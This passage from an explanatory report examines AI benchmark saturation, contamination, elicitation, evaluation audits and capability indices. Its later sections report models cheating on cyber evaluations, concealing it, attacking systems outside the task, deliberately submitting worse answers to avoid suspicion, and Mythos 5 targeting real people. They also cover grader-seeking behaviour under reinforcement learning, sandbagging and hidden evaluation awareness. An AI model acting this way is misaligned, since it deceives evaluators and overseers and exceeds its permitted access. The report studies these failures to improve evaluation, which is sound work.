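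Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. It launched in January 2025 with about 2,500 expert-written questions, after those that the frontier models of the time could answer were discarded, and the best models scored below 10%. Vellum reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, compared with 57.8% and 63.8% for Fable 5. Gains have become small while scores are still well below 100%. This could be because the remaining questions are very hard or because many of their answer keys are wrong, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

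FrontierMath shows how much the answer key can matter. Epoch AI commissioned these mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. GPT-4o scored 0% in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcements. So the old version was usable for ranking models, but it overstated how much they had left to solve.

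On the corrected version, Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, according to the news site The Decoder. Tier 4 consists of 43 problems that Epoch AI considers exceptionally difficult. Problems that are harder for mathematicians are evidently no longer harder for this model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model of the same name "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and tests on the rest, so 98% would be 40 out of 41.

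The Decoder also reports that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of 2026. Some of the rise since then may come from the corrections, so a fair comparison requires testing both models on the same version of the benchmark.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen, rather than how much it knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power, and Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

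ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and frontier systems started again from below 5%. The often-quoted human score of 100% applies only to groups, since at least two of the two to ten people who tried each task solved it. Individual attempts succeeded 62% of the time, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. A model that scores 75% is therefore well below human level by the first figure and well above it by the second. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* records that the best score rose from 54% in December 2025 to 98% by April 2026.

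In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The makers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, so people who gave up don't affect the baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The next OpenAI figure is 7.8%, for Astra's predecessor (Januschewsky, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra itself scored 62.7% in September.

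After the logistic conversion, the two gains in that sequence are almost exactly equal, at 3.0 steps each, although the raw scores look like an explosion. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency rather than the share of correct answers, so the curve is only a rough guide here. It still shows that the last improvement needn't have been bigger than the one before, even though it added 55 points to the score and the earlier one added seven.

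Astra also has a second score, 99.9%, and people argued about the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffolding carries forward only the notes a model writes, while an alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffolding, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and at least 96.7% with the adapter.

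*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software, which seems too strong. The adapter helps the model remember its earlier thinking and, according to ARC Prize, contains nothing about the games. Human players also remember their earlier thinking, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people. The standard scaffolding is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all work under the same restriction.

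With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. It reports that efficiency still separates people from brute-force approaches, but that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. It also says that Astra's result doesn't prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the result is impressive and that open-ended real-world tasks are likely to cause trouble.

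### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and filtered out the bad ones. A model fixes a bug if its code passes hidden tests. For about 18 months, nearly every AI developer reported a score on it.

By early 2026 the record score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This could have been the usual slowdown as scores near the top of a benchmark, or flawed problems could have been holding scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of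 the 138.

Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. In one problem, the hidden test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements from memory. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It had a competitive reason, since Claude models held the record. But it published its examples, and Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

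The later scores support the decision. If 59.4% of 138 problems are flawed, then about 82 are, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%. CodingFleet lists a Claude model at 93.9%, which means it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have passed some by guessing conventional names, and some were perhaps never as impossible as the engineers thought. The obvious other explanation is that it had memorized the solutions.

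OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has harder problems and shows fewer signs of memorisation. The Decoder reported that by June 2026 Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on it, nearly the same as the record on the old benchmark when OpenAI dropped it.

The coding company Cognition instead raised the standard for passing. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders use hidden tests and a checklist from the maintainer that covers matters such as style and the project's conventions. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on FrontierCode.

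### What a saturated benchmark is evidence of

Saturation shows that the best systems can now do the tested tasks under the tested conditions, with success defined by the scoring rule. For example, a model that solves 40 out of 41 research-level mathematics problems disproves the claim that models can't solve such problems.

Going further requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A review that Margondai and colleagues cite found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark it examined, because the designers hadn't defined the ability clearly or the tasks didn't represent it well. Costa suggests checking a score against a different test of the same ability and against results outside any test.

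Software engineering fails the first check. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode both measure whether a model can work on real software, but one model scores 80% on the first and 29% on the second. Passing hidden tests is a real ability, but maintainers want more than that. Saturating a coding benchmark therefore doesn't show mastery of software engineering.

Mathematics does much better on the second check. While models were saturating FrontierMath, AI also proved theorems that no one had proved before. These theorems weren't part of any benchmark, and nobody could have trained a model on the proofs. They also suggest that FrontierMath now understates what the best systems can do, since a model that can barely solve the hardest problem on a test gets the same score as one that could solve far harder problems.

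The ARC Prize contest gives a good reason not to infer human-level generality from a high benchmark score. Entrants build systems specifically for ARC-AGI tasks, and the winning ones run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's top score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. If a purpose-built program can get 91%, then that score doesn't require general intelligence, even on a test designed to detect it. The same score means more from a general model like Astra because that model can also do many other things, but then those other abilities are the evidence for its generality.

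None of these benchmarks contains a task that would distinguish the best human organisation from something better, so a saturated benchmark can't show whether superintelligence is near or far away.

### Whether faster saturation means faster progress

Each benchmark's fall proves little by itself, but the falls seem to be coming faster:

| Benchmark | Released | First score of about 87% or more | Time |
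|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 2023–24 | 3–4 years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | December 2024 | 13 months |
| FrontierMath, main set | November 2024 | Mid-2026 | About 19 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not yet | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By April 2026 | About 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 (with adapter) | Under 6 months |

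Genewein and colleagues take quicker saturation across many benchmarks as a sign that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly. The argument has some force because the newer tests are harder than the older ones, they cover quite different skills, and models from competing companies have saturated them.

But designers choose how hard a benchmark is at launch. Nobody publishes a test that current models already pass, and Humanity's Last Exam was built only from questions that models had failed. A new benchmark is therefore, almost by design, just too hard for the best current models, and they would master it fairly soon even if progress were slow. Developers then work to raise their scores on it. OpenAI trained o3 on the public practice tasks for ARC-AGI-1, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the startup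 Poetiq gained about 15 points on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks by tuning the prompts and code around an existing model.

The ARC series offers some evidence for this reply. By April 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 98%, yet GPT-5.5 managed 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. If the earlier progress had been in a general ability to handle new problems, one would expect more of it to carry over. (Scores that low are at the floor, though, where a good deal of improvement can stay hidden.)

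A benchmark's starting point explains why scores begin near zero, but not why models now cross the gap in months when they used to take years. Better-targeted training, steeper slopes or faster general progress could each explain that. The table alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit the pattern. Faster saturation is much better evidence of general progress when scores also rise on tests that developers had no reason to target, or when there are also results from outside tests, as in mathematics.

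### ASI-Bench

In August 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues released *ASI-BENCH*, a benchmark of 60 research tasks across 11 scientific fields. They argue that superintelligence requires AI to explore the unknown and create new knowledge, while most benchmarks test either known answers or tasks for which people have already supplied the method. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building and checking the tasks.

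Each task comes with three levels of guidance, while the data, the required outputs and the scoring stay the same. One task is to predict how a two-dimensional physical system will evolve. At level B1, the AI system gets the governing equation, the numerical method and the steps for solving it. At B2, it gets only the type of equation and some suitable methods. At B3, it gets the observations and the goal, and has to work out the rest. A further condition, B4, adds irrelevant information to B3.

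| Guidance | Average of 18 AI systems | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| B1: full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| B2: method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| B3: goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| B4: B3 plus distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Nearly all of the drop comes between B1 and B2, where removing the step-by-step procedure lowers scores by 22 points on average. Removing the method as well lowers them by only another 2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly higher without being told the method, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems are reasonably good at choosing a method but bad at turning it into a working procedure. This finding is more specific than anything a single leaderboard score could show, and it is the best argument for the benchmark.

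The scoring method may also explain some of the drop. It relies on reference results, and a system that follows the prescribed procedure is more likely to match them than one that makes its own reasonable choices. The reviewers did look for unfair scoring, but experts also reviewed SWE-bench Verified, and its tests still rejected good solutions for much the same reason.

The name ASI-Bench is harder to defend. Each task has a reference solution its makers could already produce, so a perfect score would mean that an AI system can do what a few dozen specialists know how to do. The 31,000 hours come to about 15 working years, most of them spent building and checking tasks rather than solving them, whereas the hypothetical expert group in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence would have some 300,000 working years. The results also compare AI systems only with one another,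 so even a claim that one of them has reached human level would lack a baseline. ASI-Bench tests how independently AI can carry out computational research, an ability that a superintelligence would need but that a good doctoral student also needs.

It will probably still produce headlines. The best system scores about 52 at B3, and raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest reasoning setting to its highest added 11 points. If the scores roughly follow a logistic curve, the best system is now at the steepest part, where an ordinary improvement raises the score most.

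## Checking that a score reflects what the system can do

A score can be too high because the system remembered the answers or cheated instead of solving the problems, or too low because the test didn't give it a fair chance. Both errors can affect the same score and partly cancel out. It makes sense to check for inflation first, since better prompting can't make an inflated score valid.

| Step | Fault | Effect on score | Sign |
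|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test items in the training data | Too high | The score drops on new items of the same difficulty |
| 2 | Gaming the grader | Too high | Answers pass the automatic check but fail when a person reads them |
| 3 | Selective reporting | Too high | Benchmarks or settings from the last announcement are missing |
| 4 | Weak elicitation | Too low | A different prompt or set of tools gives a higher score |
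| 5 | Small budget | Too low | The score is still rising when time or computing power runs out |
| 6 | Broken test environment | Too low | Every model fails the same item, or the logs show technical errors |
| 7 | A model doing less than it can | Too low | Results don't fit the model's performance on related tasks |

Anyone can do step 3 from published documents. Most of the other steps require access to the model or to transcripts, the full records of what the model did during the test.

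### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. This overlap, called contamination, means that a correct answer may only show recall. Sometimes the evidence is direct, as when models reproduced SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory. But a model that learned from a paraphrase or a forum discussion won't recite the original, so a failure to recite is only weak evidence against contamination.

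A better check is to write new items and compare the scores. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the old test and can solve a share $p$ of items it hasn't seen. Its score on the old test is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p$$

If a model scores 68% on the old test and 60% on the new one, then $c = (0.68-0.60)/(1-0.60)$, or 20%. The same amount of memorisation would raise the score of a model that can solve 90% of new items only to 92%. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most, and it can make progress look smaller than it is. A real gain of 30 points, from 60% to 90%, would appear as a gain of only 24, from 68% to 92%.

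The calculation works only if the new and old items are equally hard. One way to test that is to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set existed.

### Answers that satisfy the grader

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the web for solutions, some attacked machines outside the task, and some probed the test software for the answer. The rate of cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter.

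AISI used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the transcripts. AISI treats the counts as minimums because this monitor misses some cases. Asking the models afterwards worked badly. They often didn't acknowledge what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Evaluators can't rely on implausibly high scores to reveal cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

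Evaluators can also read the work by hand. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review (*Progress Report*, 2025). The agent wasn't necessarily cheating, since tests also miss honest shortcomings. Evaluators can also include a few impossible tasks, because any pass on them must be illegitimate. AISI once set an impossible task by accident when it misconfigured a test. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

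AISI manually reviews transcripts before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge cheating has not inflated them. The review takes time and could miss some cheating. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse, because it can teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish the two.

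Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in their behaviour shows how much the model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

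They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the effect of the grader's supposed preferences also grew on average, though more on some tests than on others. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved, the effect changed comparatively little. This suggests that training didn't just make the model more suggestible.

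The run included no safety training, so 87% isn't an estimate for the released version of o3. The experiment measures a tendency and doesn't show how many points it added to any benchmark score. But if the tendency grows with more reinforcement learning, the same flaw in a grader will inflate later models' scores more than earlier ones', and some apparent progress will come from the flaw.

### Selective reporting

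A developer's announcement can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer chooses the benchmarks, the settings and which attempts count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, gives an example. Six models averaged 42% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam when each used its whole computing budget on one long attempt. They averaged 61% when the same budget was split into ten attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The 61% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is correct.

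Repeating a test and publishing the best run has a similar effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points above the model's true average. That is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond.

The easiest check is to compare the new announcement with the developer's previous one and see which results are missing. There may be a good reason for an omission, such as a benchmark's retirement, but the developer should give it. Another useful check is whether competitors' models had the same tools and number of attempts.

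### Weak elicitation and small budgets

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, time and computing power to draw out a model's best performance. If testers do it badly, the score will be lower than the model is capable of. The choice of software alone can change the score a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of budget. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and counted budgets in tokens, the chunks of text (usually a little shorter than a word) that a model reads and writes. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task and needed only one to be correct. The table compares results at the upper end of the usual published budgets with results at a larger budget.

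| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the models averaged about 62% with ten million tokens, but a tester who stopped at one million would have reported about 51%. The size of this gain is very uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. The gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per run, and the margin on the average is ±11.0 points. Newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

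The rows aren't directly comparable, because the FrontierMath budget grew tenfold while the SWE-bench Pro budget nearly doubled. HealthBench is the most convincing case of a budget that was already big enough, since using over 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from telling the models after each attempt whether they were right. The gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running tests, but someone who doesn't know the answer to their own question can't.

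A fixed budget can also make progress look slower than it is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting scores against budget and comparing generations of models over the same range. If a developer publishes only one score, it helps to know how the runs ended. Without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, compared with 8% on SWE-bench Pro, so the TerminalBench scores are more likely to be too low.

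### Broken tests and deliberate underperformance

Some failures have nothing to do with the model. The software may lack a file that the task needs, a server may time out, or the hidden tests may reject correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single call to the model hit their 90-minute limit, so that those timeouts wouldn't count as wrong answers. If no model ever solves an item, a person should check it, ideally by trying to complete it in the same environment.

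Finally, a model may deliberately do worse than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging. This is the hardest of these faults to rule out, because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods in December 2025. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of underperformance, and METR judged sandbagging unlikely.

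AISI's results on cheating are a reason for caution about such reviews, since the reasoning often left out what mattered. METR's experiments with hints are more encouraging for complicated behaviour. When a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, that reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in use, because the model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test than when the consequences look real. The awareness does no harm if the behaviour is the same in both cases, but if it differs, running more tests of the same kind won't make the results a better guide.

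Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). This does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it acted on such a conclusion.

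In 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection seems right, because nobody can correct a test result without knowing the direction of the error.

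A model's output can greatly understate its awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated. In a July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 targeted real people during a test and often reasoned, without good grounds, that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

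A model's awareness that it is being tested affects measurements of behaviour more directly than measurements of capability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which measure whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model can't prove a theorem just by noticing that it is being tested, so a pass still demonstrates the ability. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of alignment if the model has recognised the test. For capability scores, the main risk is that awareness makes it easier for the model to sandbag or game the grader.

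### The August 2026 audit of public evidence

Even if each score is sound, a series of scores may not support a trend. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data couldn't support the forecast without strong assumptions, and published an audit of the data instead. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. Costa asked five questions:

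1. Is it clear what the forecast is about?
2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome?
3. Has anyone worked out how scores on different versions of a benchmark correspond?
4. Do the records include the test conditions and computing budget?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source?

The second question revealed the largest gap in the data. Costa wanted to relate the computing power used in training to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a training estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no training estimate, including every one from 2026. A chart of capability against training compute therefore has the least data on the models that most people want to know about.

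Seven systems had results on both versions of METR's time horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, though with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6. Joining old and new results into a single curve could therefore show an acceleration that came from the change of test.

Another problem, found with the fifth question, is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's approach could affect all 52. The concentration is partly due to how Costa chose the sample, which had to serve an analysis built around METR's measure. Costa doesn't present the 73% as METR's share of all AI evaluation, and it shouldn't be read that way.

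### Unreleased models and outside evaluators

Public scores lag behind the systems developers have. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5 and has a section on the report's coverage of unreleased models. "No AI can do this yet" usually means that no public model has done it in a published test.

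Outside evaluators can help bring scores closer to what a system can do if developers give them access. Developers don't always do so. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model without tests by the institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed AISI. Access can also be partial. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it couldn't see their full reasoning.

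Evaluators inside a laboratory can test models before release, ask what was in the training data, compare their own scores with the developer's best internal results, and read complete transcripts. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Access to a model's internal workings can also reveal awareness that the model doesn't put into words, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access.

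But access doesn't make the tests any harder. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it relied partly on information from Anthropic. Independence is also a difficulty, because Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's draft summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. METR later had much more internal information for its study of AI research at Anthropic, but that information doesn't cover what OpenAI or Google DeepMind has yet to release.

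## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

No single benchmark can compare the language models of 2023 with those of 2026. Epoch AI's results for five models on three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty show why:

| Model | Released | GSM8K (school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition papers) | FrontierMath, main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 17% | – | – |
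| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Testers have little reason to run GPT-5 on GSM8K, where it would presumably get almost everything right, or Llama 2-7B on FrontierMath, where it would presumably get almost nothing right. As a result, the two models have no test in common. But GPT-4 shares one test with each of them, and a capability index uses such overlaps to put all the models on one scale.

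### Item response theory

Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, since 60% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. The estimates depend on each other, because a pupil shows ability by getting hard questions right and a question is hard if able pupils get it wrong. Both can be found at once, as in simultaneous equations, if enough pupils answer some of the same questions.

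In the simplest version, the Rasch model, questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version also gives each question a slope, which describes how sharply it separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies this version to individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks.

For many benchmarks, only the overall score is public, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark as one question. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence on the index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

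### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, with scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Most of the table is empty. The paper's version had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the cells. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

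The index uses the same logistic curve as the earlier discussion of saturation, here written σ:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C-D))$$

Suppose the slope $\alpha$ is 1. A model that scores 88% on a benchmark must have a capability $C$ that is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty $D$, because $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. A model that scores 27% on the same benchmark must be 1 unit below $D$, because $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. The two models therefore differ in capability by 3 units, whatever the value of $D$.

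The same arithmetic can link two models that share no benchmark. Suppose three models have these scores, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 88% |

The middle model is 3 units above the old one on the easy benchmark, and the new model is 3 units above the middle one on the hard benchmark, so the new model is 6 units above the old one. We can also use the formula to estimate the missing scores, which are about 2% for the old model on the hard benchmark and about 99% for the new model on the easy one.

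A link like this can pass on errors. If the middle model had memorised some of the easy test and scored 95% instead of 88%, both it and the new model would appear about one unit more capable, even though the new model never took that test. In the real table, many models usually link two benchmarks, so a single bad score matters much less.

Real benchmarks also have different slopes. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the rise of the index over time isn't built into the method.

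The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other value. Because the scale has no true zero, these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

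Finally, the method is Bayesian, which here means that it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI reports the average and a 90% interval. (The two anchor models have no interval, because their values are fixed.) Epoch AI gives these figures for three reasoning models:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
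| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The lead of o3 over o1 looks solid. Gemini's interval overlaps both others, so its place between them is less certain. The intervals also don't cover every kind of error. If developers had all trained for the same benchmark, its scores would be misleading but not noisy.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change the scores of old models. In an earlier edition, o3 scored about 144, nearly three points lower. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so that difference equals more than two months of progress. It's therefore safer to compare ECI scores from different articles only if they come from the same edition.

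### What the Rosetta Stone paper validated

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, ran several checks on an earlier version of the method. The most informative compared capability scores with METR's time horizon, a measure outside the index that is based on task length. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models.

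They also compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This is less impressive than the time-horizon result because the formula was fitted to these same scores.

Another check was to refit the index a hundred times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 of the paper's units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

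To check whether developers tune models to the benchmarks they report, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which major developers had reported scores with those for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

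These checks support the index as a summary of benchmark results and a fair predictor of at least one other measure. They don't show that a unit always stands for the same amount of capability, and one check gives reason to doubt it. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the data just as well.

### Anthropic's AECI

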